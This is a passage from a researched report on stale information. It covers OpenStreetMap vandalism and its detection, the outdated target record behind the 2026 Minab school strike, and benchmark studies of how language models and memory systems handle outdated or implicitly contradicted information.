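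HeiGIT recommended raising the limit to 2,000 or 2,500 edits an hour. A limit of 2,000 would have reduced the number of humanitarian mappers affected from 1,904 to 312 and still caught a large share of the changesets from deleted accounts. Because most of the affected changesets were in a few countries, especially Ukraine, HeiGIT also suggested applying a limit only in certain regions.

OpenStreetMap relies on contributors to share its goals, follow its procedures and map only things that others can verify. The vandals did none of this, and a few Israeli mappers and members of the Data Working Group formed a temporary alliance to deal with them. Grinberger and Minghini see this flexibility as a strength, because the project could reorganise quickly in an emergency. They also see a danger in it, because a handful of people reacting to a local event changed the rules for the whole world without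 general agreement, and other groups could do the same for worse reasons. A later paper, *What happens when VGI is threatened* (2025), describes the tension between making the project less vulnerable and keeping it open.

That conflict is hard to resolve because damaging the map takes much less effort than repairing it. In *Cyber attacks in the OSM space*, a discussion on OpenStreetMap's forum, one contributor warned that a vandal can waste a lot of other people's time with little of their own. Another replied that the project cannot fully prevent abuse without closing the map to the public, whose contributions are its most important source of data. As the previous section showed, records go stale in places with too few mappers, so a rule that drives away beginners may prevent some vandalism but leave more records out of date.

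A limit on editing speed reduces mass deletion, as intended, but it doesn't protect the closure tag on the delivery company's bridge, because removing one tag takes a single edit.

### Can software recognise vandalism?

Software could look for suspicious edits one at a time. The best-documented attempt is Ovid, a neural network that Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022), in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, trained to classify each changeset as vandalism or normal. It uses three kinds of information:

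- **The changeset:** how many objects the person created, changed and deleted, how large an area the edits cover, which editing program they used, whether they listed aerial imagery, and how long their comment is.
- **The user:** the age of the account, the number of weeks in which it has been active, how much it has created, changed and deleted before, and how often it has used the map's most common tags.
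- **Each edit:** the type of object, its version number, how many people have edited it, how long ago the last change was, whether its tags are standard ones, and whether its name has changed.

A changeset can contain many harmless edits and one bad one. Ovid therefore uses an attention mechanism, which learns to give more weight to the edits most useful for spotting vandalism. For very large changesets, Ovid leaves out the individual edits and uses only the other two kinds of information.

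Tempelmeier and Demidova built their main dataset from changesets that other mappers had reverted between 2014 and 2019 with the word "vandalism" in the comment. They added an equal number of random changesets, for 18,276 in all, and kept a fifth for testing. Their detector, Ovid, caught 83% of the vandalism in the test set, and 80% of the changesets it flagged were vandalism. On a separate set of about 2,000 changesets, half of which the community had identified by hand as vandalism, both figures were about 70%.

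Older detectors did worse than Ovid. OSMPatrol, which uses fixed rules, caught 96% of the vandalism in the main test, but only by flagging almost everything. A neural network that reads a text description of each changeset came close to Ovid in that test but caught only 20% of the vandalism in the second set.

Ovid's alarms would be wrong far more often on the live map than in its tests, because half of each test set was vandalism. The published figures imply that Ovid wrongly flagged about 20% of the normal changesets in the main test. At the estimated vandalism rate of 0.2%, 100,000 live changesets would include 200 cases of vandalism. Ovid would catch about 166 of them and raise about 20,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

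Tempelmeier and Demidova suggest that a stricter setting of Ovid could block vandalism automatically. In their test, 97% of the alarms at this setting were correct, but it caught only 20% of the vandalism. At the live map's rate of vandalism, it would catch about 40 of the 200 vandalism changesets and block around 600 normal ones, or 15 for every one it caught. Ovid's alarms could still help people decide what to inspect first, which they also propose.

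Many of the false alarms would probably involve edits by beginners. When the researchers removed the information about users, Ovid's accuracy on the second test set fell from 70% to 54%, little better than guessing, so much of what the model has learned is about who is editing. Most of the Pokémon vandals had new accounts, and 97% of their changesets came from the default editing program on OpenStreetMap's website. But about 450 people make their first edit on an average day, according to HeiGIT, and honest beginners can also choose the wrong tags or delete something by mistake.

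The training data may reinforce this confusion. If a mapper impatiently labelled a beginner's mistake "vandalism" when reverting it, Ovid would have been trained to treat that mistake as malice. Juhász and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their study, since a mapper without local knowledge can misjudge another editor's intent.

A careful vandal could also exploit Ovid's trust in experienced users. Tempelmeier and Demidova argue that this takes a lot of work, because the vandal would have to keep a fake account active for a long time. Their tests assumed that nobody was trying to evade detection. But the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q4 2023* describes a troll in Germany who made legitimate-looking edits, apparently as cover for childish ones such as spelling out names with buildings. In at least one other case, a vandal seems to have taken over an established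 mapper's account.

### Reverted edits survive in copies

In 2018, a vandal defaced New York's name in OpenStreetMap. Volunteers removed the defacement, but it appeared in Mapbox's products 20 days later. It was one of more than 80 changes the vandal attempted across New York and other parts of the world, according to *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name* (Villarreal, 2018). Mapbox blocked all the others.

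The Map Room reports that Mapbox's system flagged the New York label on 16 August, six days after the edit, so the reviewer approved a change that was no longer in OpenStreetMap. The label appeared on Mapbox's public map another two weeks later. If anyone had compared it with the live OpenStreetMap during that time, they would have seen that it was out of date, without having to judge whether it was offensive.

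The volume of work may have contributed to the mistake. According to Gundersen, Mapbox reviewed 70,000 map changes on an average day and blocked about 50 incidents of vandalism, so reviewers were approving almost everything they saw. The software had marked the new label as significant because it changed a major feature of the map, but it did not treat the word "Jew" as an additional risk, since the word appears in many legitimate names. Gundersen concluded that one person's error had defeated the system, and promised a second review.

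A slur was live on Mapbox's map for about four hours on 30 August 2018, and Mapbox removed it 57 minutes after a customer reported it. Bloomberg's *‘Digital Graffiti’ on Mapbox Highlights the Pitfalls of Open Data* (2018) reported that the slur appeared in dozens of apps, including the Weather Channel's. Some people may have seen it for longer because their phones had stored the bad map.

Other copies have kept bad data too. Ballatore describes Afghan students who gave joke names, such as "Hillbilly Hameed", to streets that had no official name or a disputed one. The names later appeared in Apple Maps. In 2023, some of OpenStreetMap's own map images also showed vandalism for longer than users expected after volunteers had removed it from the data. Technical changes later that year greatly reduced the problem.

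Copying the map less often lowers the chance of copying a short-lived false edit but lengthens the time that a copied one stays in use. Suppose someone falsely marks the bridge as open and a mapper corrects it a day later. A company that copies the map once a week has a one-in-seven chance of copying the false version, and will then use it for a week. A company that copies it every four weeks has a one-in-28 chance, but will use it for four weeks. Over many such edits, both companies rely on false data for an average of one day per edit. The second company has older data the rest of the time and is no safer unless it uses the delay to remove edits that mappers have since reverted.

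That calculation assumes that vandals don't know or care when the map is copied. Pokémon GO players did care, because their edits helped them only once the game had copied them. Juhász and colleagues found that vandalism peaked around the game's map updates, and suggested that more continuous updates might reduce it. Players learned of an update by watching for changes on their phones. Someone targeting the delivery company could predict the copying more easily, because Overture announces its release dates and gives the cutoff date for the OpenStreetMap data in each release.

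## What went wrong with the target database before the Minab school strike?

Military target databases can go out of date just as volunteer maps can, with far worse consequences. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once belonged to the base. The official US target database still listed the building as a military site.

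People approved the strike, and no autonomous agent chose the target alone. The US military did use AI software to plan the campaign, and accounts differ on how much the software contributed. But any AI agent that relied on the same database would have read the same wrong label.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that he later acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible. The Pentagon has not published its full inquiry, so most of the evidence comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

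Casualty figures differ too. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, CNN) cites Iranian state media for a toll of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Other reports give 168 as the total death toll. On 9 April, the local prosecutor revised that total to 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in wars, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children.

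The published accounts describe four failures. Nobody updated the official record when the building became a school. An analyst noticed the change, but the correction stayed in another system. Warnings that the data was old did not stop the strike, and the speed of the campaign left little time to check.

### The record was not updated

The school's separation from the base had been visible in satellite images for about ten years. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore describe images from 2013 showing the school and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, and that the site had gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Images from December 2025 show dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

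There was also evidence on the ground and online that the building was a school. Reuters reported in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* that the school had a website and had been online for years, and Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings. It is less clear when the school opened. Officials told The New York Times that the building had not always been a school, so the fence does not show when the military label became wrong.

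The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies much of the US military's information about potential targets and is responsible for the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s. Bloomberg's Katrina Manson described the database's problems in a June report, translated into Russian as InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026). People still enter data into the MIDB by hand. In the mid-2010s, some target records for Syria and other low-priority areas were 10 to 20 years out of date, and some intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them.

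The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which would automate more of the work but is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a version of the same reporting in the Los Angeles Times.

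Records of low-priority places often go stale because few people look at them, as with rural roads on OpenStreetMap. According to The New York Times, Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA. The agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

A backlog of outdated target records takes a long time to clear. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old records on targets there, using new satellite images and other intelligence. According to Manson's sources, updating the critical information took more than a year.

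The US military made a similar mistake in 1999, long before it had modern AI. During the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. According to the New York Times, military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were "spread thin".

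### The correction stayed in another system

Manson's sources say that an intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran recorded in 2019 that the building had become a school. The analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached military commanders. At least two of the databases in which analysts record what they see in images have never been connected to the target database.

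A US official gave a similar account in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The official said that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not spread widely enough among the agencies and military staffs involved. The people who prepared the targets did not know that the building was a school.

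An analyst had checked again, drawn the right conclusion and written it down, but the MIDB record gave its readers no link to that note. On a volunteer map, the usual problem is that nobody goes back to check, though an OpenStreetMap object at least has a changeset number that readers can follow.

Staff examined the site several times after 2019 but did not correct the target database, according to Manson. If those reviews relied on the existing label, they would have repeated the error. A list of review dates could also have made the record look well maintained.

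Manson also cites an earlier New York Times report that targeting staff used images nobody had updated for seven years. Images from about 2019 would already have shown the fence and the separate entrance. If both reports are right, old images cannot fully explain the mistake, because they contained evidence against the label. To catch the error, someone still had to compare them with older images and question why a building labeled as naval had a playground.

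The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of protected places, such as schools, hospitals and mosques. A good list might have caught the error despite the wrong label in MIDB. But Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date. A Pentagon office had been updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the office. The Associated Press does not establish whether the school was on the list.

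### The warning did not stop the strike

The target databases contained warnings about old data. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of its three sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision directly contributed to the strike.

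Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises CNN's report, says that both MIDB and MARS indicated that information needed updating before use, and that a target needed a senior officer's approval to go onto a strike list. According to Common Dreams, which also summarised the report, the systems' messages told commanders that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted".

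If CNN's sources are right, the software detected that the data was out of date but left the decision to an officer who was under pressure to move quickly. As with Mapbox's defaced New York label, a person could dismiss the warning without first checking the facts.

The number of warnings may also have mattered. Harici reports that the records for multiple targets were more than ten years old. If a large share of the targets had the same warning, the school would not have stood out, and refusing every flagged target would have delayed much of the opening attack. No published data show how many targets had warnings or how many of those the commanders sent back for checking.

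The evidence for the bypass is weaker than the evidence for the disconnected databases. Manson and the Associated Press both report that the analyst's finding did not reach the right people, while the evidence for the bypass comes mainly from CNN's three unnamed sources. When CNN asked about the bypass, the White House said only that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

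Other checks should have followed the warnings. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify it with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, according to The New York Times. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, are also responsible for checking what they receive. These checks sometimes don't happen in fast-moving situations, such as the first days of a war.

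A further, optional process called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that Centcom reviewed its targets before the campaign, though it is unclear whether anyone started this extra vetting. One former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI program Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

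The laws of war also require an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). What is feasible depends partly on the time available, but commanders who start a war usually have some control over its timetable.

### There was little time to verify

Military staff and analysts had thousands of targets to update before the war and could not finish in time. Harici reports that they prioritized moving targets that the US was likely to strike first and places that posed an immediate threat to its forces. Fixed buildings were a lower priority, so nobody updated the record for the base beside the school.

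That order makes sense for confirming where a target is, since a missile launcher may move within an hour while a building stays in place for decades. But the people who use a building can change while its coordinates stay the same, and that is what mattered at Minab. The order of checks should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do (a later section covers rules for when to verify a record).

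The campaign moved much faster than the earlier work on North Korea. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat who studies technology and conflict, says in the article that military operators had very little time to review the intelligence on each target.

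Some review probably took place shortly before the attack. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), people usually check the targets again 24 to 48 hours beforehand and, if they see something odd, can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer who saw only the old information would have had little reason to ask for this, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

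Centcom's team that looked for danger to civilians had also shrunk from ten people to one full-time employee before the war, according to Harici. Current and former staff of the military's civilian-harm program told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented deaths in Iran, but that it could have made a difference.

### How much did AI contribute?

Early reports mostly blamed people. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs caused the error, but officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that they considered it a common kind of wartime human error. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) likewise compares Minab with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one that hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people,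 and another that killed 10 civilians in 2021.

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, also blamed human error. They said that the Minab base would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance. It had probably been on a list that the US compiled over decades. AI mostly helps the military find targets that are unknown or moving.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That would be true only of a system instructed to look beyond the target database. A program that relied on MIDB would have repeated its label, however good it was at reading images. A human analyst had already spotted the school in 2019, so better detection alone would not have corrected the database.

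Bloomberg's September account of the unreleased inquiry, summarised in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), gives AI a larger role. Officials familiar with the findings described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

The main system was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It brings satellite images, radar and other intelligence into one program, which lets staff plan a strike in minutes instead of the hours or days it would once have taken. Albergotti reports that it can also suggest targets and help staff rank ways to attack them.

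Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. These descriptions could overlap, since a "point of interest" may become a target once an officer approves it.

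The early and later accounts can be reconciled. The label was wrong because people had not updated the database, and the error predated the military's use of language models by years. AI could still have made the error more dangerous by helping planners prepare more strikes than reviewers could check. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that harm to civilians often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI simply copies the way the military already works, Lewis said, "it can speed up that type of error".

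How much AI contributed to the strike therefore depends on details that are not public. If Maven hid the database's warnings or moved the base up the list, its design contributed directly. If it displayed the warnings clearly and commanders dismissed them, the main fault lies with the commanders and the pace they set. O'Connor reports that, according to former officials, AI-supported systems in the war largely worked as programmed. That fits either possibility, since the design itself may have been bad.

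### What has changed since the strike?

The inquiry's findings were still unpublished on 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike, according to O'Connor. A general from outside Centcom led the inquiry and submitted a version of the report in April. In May, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). On 13 July, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

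The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. After a notable strike, the DIA would normally review all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this review by early July, and that Centcom had let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed. Commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used the information. A US official disputed part of this account, saying the independent inquiry was meant to replace the DIA's review and the two could not run at the same time.

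In April, the Pentagon covered the disconnected databases in a revision of an unpublished targeting document, which Bloomberg has seen. The revised document calls for everyone involved in targeting to share standardised intelligence and not to rely on local databases. This addresses the problem of the analyst's note, but the Pentagon acknowledges in the document that the military has no single solution for connecting its many systems. It is unclear whether the strike prompted the revision.

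Some targeting experts want AI to check the records. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. The Pentagon later announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder sees as a step toward this. Neither the proposal nor the announcement shows that targeting now requires such a check.

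A cross-check against public sources might well have flagged the Minab school, which had a website and appeared in business listings. It would work less well for places with little public information, and public maps also contain errors. An enemy that knew about the check could add a fake school to the map of a real base. At Minab, the databases had already produced a warning, so a second one would have helped only if commanders had to resolve it before approving the strike.

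## Do language models notice that information is out of date?

The US target databases reportedly included warnings to commanders that some records were old. Most documents an agent retrieves have no such warning, so the language model has to work out whether they are still accurate. Tests published since 2025 suggest that models now do this fairly well when they have an old and a new version side by side, both dated. They do much worse when they have only the old version, or when newer information implies a change without stating it.

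### Why search returns old passages

The search program in an ordinary RAG system takes no account of time. It converts the question and each passage into embeddings, then measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. The result is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. The formula has no term for when the passage was written. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions differ by one number, so a question about the policy matches both almost equally well.

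The delivery company's files might contain an old notice that the bridge is open to lorries and a new one that it is closed to lorries. If the agent searches for "is the bridge open to lorries", the old notice could rank higher because its wording is closer to the question.

Keyword search has the same weakness. For *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine that covered current and earlier versions of Wikipedia articles. When it ranked pages by keywords alone, the top five results included a current page for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%.

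The researchers then lowered the scores of older pages. Outdated pages now appeared for only 50% of questions, but current pages also became rarer, at 70%, probably because an age penalty also pushes down old pages that are still correct. MRAG, a search method designed for questions about time, lost more of the current material. In a test on passages, it cut the share of questions with an outdated passage in the top five from 55% to 6%, but the share with a current passage fell from 73% to 32%.

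### How much harm does an outdated passage do?

HoH is also a benchmark of how language models respond to the passages that search returns. To build it, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. Software picked out the sentences that had changed, and a small language model discarded those where only the wording was different. A larger model then wrote questions whose answers had changed. For example, the June copy named Lord de Mauley as Master of the Horse, a post in the British royal household, and the July copy named Lord Ashton of Hyde. The full set has 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 of them for testing.

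The tests used two sizes of Llama 3.1 (70 billion and 8 billion parameters) and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and instructions to give an up-to-date answer or reply "Unsure" if the model was not sure.

In the results below, the remaining answers were "Unsure" or similar. Except in the last row, the model also received two passages on related subjects that did not contain the answer.

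| What the model received | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current passage | 93% right, 4% wrong | 89% right, 5% wrong | 77% right, 4% wrong |
| Current and outdated passages | 81% right, 15% wrong | 69% right, 19% wrong | 54% right, 20% wrong |
| Outdated passage | 14% right, 81% wrong | 12% right, 77% wrong | 8% right, 69% wrong |
| No passages | 9% right, 29% wrong | 4% right, 15% wrong | 1% right, 2% wrong |

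Adding one outdated passage more than tripled the larger Llama model's wrong answers, even though the current passage was also there. GPT-4o, tested on 1,000 questions, went from 4% wrong answers to 16%. Irrelevant passages did little harm. Giving the larger Llama model six of them instead of one changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point.

An outdated passage on its own was worse than no passage. The larger Llama model declined to answer most questions when it had no passages, but with only the outdated one it rarely declined and was usually wrong. An agent that gets the answer "Unsure" can search again or ask someone, whereas a confident wrong answer may lead it to act, for example by sending out a van.

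However, the test with only an outdated passage is weak evidence of whether models can recognise old information. A person who had read only the June page would also have named Lord de Mauley. The only clue was that the page was a few months old, and most facts don't change in a few months. The test with both passages is better evidence of a failing, because the later passage was correct and the models had been asked for up-to-date information.

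Putting the newest passage first does not reliably help. With two irrelevant passages included, this order raised the larger Llama model's accuracy from 81% to 88% but lowered Qwen's from 54% to 41%. Qwen did best when the newest passage came last.

The outdated passages in this test were earlier versions of the same articles, so they looked unusually similar to the current ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that outdated information on the web comes from many sources and varies much more.

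### Do dates help?

Stronger models can also abandon a correct answer after reading an outdated document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed in medicine, law, software or online platform policy. They counted an error only when a model answered correctly by itself and then wrongly after reading one outdated document. GPT-5.5 did this on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had first answered correctly. Despite the paper's title, nobody had planted these documents or altered them to mislead.

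Models accept outdated documents partly because the prompt tells them to. When the prompt told Llama and Qwen models to follow the document over their own knowledge, they abandoned 66% and 75% of their correct answers, respectively. Without that instruction, they abandoned 30% and 37%. A designer may have good reason to include the instruction, because RAG is usually meant to correct what a model learned in training, but the instruction also makes the model more likely to accept an old document.

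The researchers then tested whether models use dates. They chose 50 cases in which official sources said when the old advice stopped applying. Each model read the same document twice, once with the current date given as before the change and once as after it. Changing the date had little effect on the answers. But when the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model answered correctly for both dates in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47 cases when that end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table.

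The models' weak response to dates alone is partly reasonable, because a document's date shows how old it is but not whether anyone has withdrawn its advice. An explicit end date supplies that information. The six-month conditional closure that Bill Ricker entered for the Massachusetts bridge included an end date, but an ordinary map record of an open bridge does not.

### What else misleads models that can search?

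An agent with web access can look for newer information, but it will usually find old pages too. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in this situation. Its benchmark, TREKBENCH, consists of 144 questions, taken from three existing collections, about facts that typically change over days or weeks.

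GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own search scored highest, at 70%. It scored 49% without search and did worse with two outside search services, at 36% and 41%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 65%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about 50%. The seven models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen, GLM, Gemma and gpt-oss families, scored between 16% and 40%.

The true scores are probably somewhat higher, because the benchmark was itself out of date. The researchers kept the original answer key, and 76% of the errors they found in it were answers that had since changed.

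They also investigated where the two best systems went wrong. For each failure they reviewed, they checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence. They then gave the model only that evidence and asked again. If it answered correctly, they added the other pages back. If the model then answered incorrectly, it had the information it needed, but the other pages misled it.

Most errors arose after the search. GPT-5.4 mishandled the evidence in 89% of its reviewed failures, and Gemini did so in all of its. A poor query or an unsuccessful search contributed to only 28% and 23% respectively, and some failures involved both kinds of error. Misleading pages were the main cause, though on harder questions the models more often misread correct evidence. Better search alone would therefore have fixed few of these failures.

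To find out which pages mislead models most, Hu and colleagues built fixed sets of documents. One of their examples concerns who has won the most Album of the Year awards. They added four mixtures of misleading pages to the correct evidence:

- **Outdated only:** pages that used to be right, such as one reporting a tie that lasted until February 2024.
- **Outdated and off-target:** the mixture also includes pages that answer a slightly different question, for example by naming the performer with the most wins. Many of these are newer than the correct page.
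- **Fakes with sources shown:** the mixture also includes old claims with new dates and invented claims, on websites with suspicious names.
- **Fakes with sources hidden:** the documents are the same, but without their web addresses.

The researchers kept the number and length of the documents similar in all four mixtures. They tested three models without web access.

| Pages added to the correct evidence | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
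|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated only | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated and off-target | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| Fakes, sources shown | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| Fakes, sources hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages cost these models only six or seven points, compared with 12 to 23 for the older models in HoH. The questions are different, so the comparison is rough, but newer models do seem better at choosing between dated versions of a fact. They may still be using a simple rule, since a model that always believed the latest page would do well against outdated ones. The off-target pages defeat that rule because they are often the most recent. (A later section covers how an agent should choose between conflicting sources of the same date.)

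Another test showed how much the models depend on labels. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web domains of correct and fake pages. Labels are a sensible guide when accurate, but OpenStreetMap's edit dates and source labels can both be misleading.

The researchers also tried three ways to help the models:

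- **Reranking** puts pages in order by relevance and date, and the model reads only the best ones. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse with it in all four tests.
- **Structured evidence** turns each page into a short record of its answer, date and source, which the model then compares. It made GPT-5.4-mini slightly better in two tests and worse in the other two.
- **Filtering** has a model judge each page for relevance and reliability before anything else reads it. With fakes present and sources shown, it raised GPT-5.4-mini from 43% to 58% and Qwen from 43% to 59%. With sources hidden, both rose to 43%.

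Filtering did not help much with outdated pages. With outdated pages alone, it lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by two points and raised Qwen's by less than one. When off-target pages were mixed in, both models scored about three points lower with the filter. The paper gives inconsistent filtering results for GLM. The gains against fake pages suggest that the models can judge a source when asked to, but often don't while answering a question.

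### When nothing says that the old information is wrong

In the tests so far, someone had written down the new fact. Often the newer information only implies that an older record is wrong. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. The new statement, combined with general knowledge about the world, must rule out something that an earlier statement supported. And nothing said since then may explicitly deny or correct the earlier statement. They write the first condition as:

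mₙ ⊨ₖ ¬vₒ(a)

This means that the new message, together with world knowledge, implies that an attribute's old value no longer holds.

The satellite images of Minab contained this kind of conflict, because the changes around the school were indirect evidence that it was no longer part of the base. For the delivery agent, the clue might be a driver's note that the buses are using the next crossing until August.

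STALE tests assistants on implicit conflicts in their memories of a user. Language models wrote its 400 scenarios, and people checked them. Half of the scenarios involve two statements about the same attribute, such as a user who lives in Seattle and later sets up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another. Each scenario places the two relevant conversations among 48 others, totaling about 150,000 tokens (word fragments).

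In one example, a user says that they love cycling ten miles to the office every day. Some time later, the user complains that a doctor wants them to keep a leg cast on for at least six more weeks. They don't mention cycling. The benchmark then asks three questions, each in a separate request:

- **Does the user still cycle to work?** This tests state resolution, the ability to recognise that the old information no longer holds. A good answer says that the user probably can't cycle at the moment.
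- **Since the user enjoys cycling to work, what scenic route could they take tomorrow?** This tests premise resistance. The model should point out the problem instead of suggesting a route.
- **I have to be at the office tomorrow morning, so what is the best way to get there?** This tests implicit policy adaptation, the ability to use the new information without a reminder. A taxi would be a sensible suggestion.

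The researchers tested nine language models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and MiniMax families. They also tested five memory systems and their own prototype, CUPMEM. The table shows selected results. The first figure in each pair is for changes to the same attribute, and the second is for changes that affect another attribute.

| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the false premise | Adapts its advice | Overall |
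|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| LightMem (best existing memory system) | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini nearly always recognised a direct change when asked about it, but when a question contained a false premise, it usually answered as if the premise were true. Users often include outdated assumptions in their requests. A dispatcher who asks for "the usual route over the bridge", for example, is unlikely to ask first whether the bridge is still open.

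Memory systems often failed even after finding the new information. LightMem retrieved it for 77.5% of the questions that contained a false premise, but still failed 99% of those. In one case, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. The model reported the move when asked directly, but gave Seattle advice when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle. The old Seattle memory ranked first in the search, and the best Austin memory ranked tenth.

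The problem began when LightMem stored the new information. At that point, its top three search results included the relevant old memory in 60.5% of cases. But it marked only 3.3% of those old memories for updating, so most stayed in the store alongside the new ones.

### Settling conflicts when new information arrives

CUPMEM tries to resolve a conflict before anyone asks a question. In the cycling example, it would work roughly as follows:

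1. It extracts the leg cast from the new conversation and stores it under health and mobility.
2. It looks for older memories that the cast might affect, including in other categories, and finds the cycling commute under routine and transport.
3. A language model decides whether to keep the old memory, replace it, or mark it as stale. Since the user has not said how they now get to work, the system can also record that the current way of commuting is unknown.
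4. When someone asks for a cycling route, the system checks what the question assumes, finds that the memory behind it is stale, and does not let the answer rely on it.

With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Much of the gain came from rejecting false premises. But CUPMEM adapted its advice in only 32% and 43% of cases, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also relies on a fixed list of categories about a person's life, so a delivery company would need a different list for bridges and roads. It cost about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem. *StaleBench* (2026) also examines such costs.

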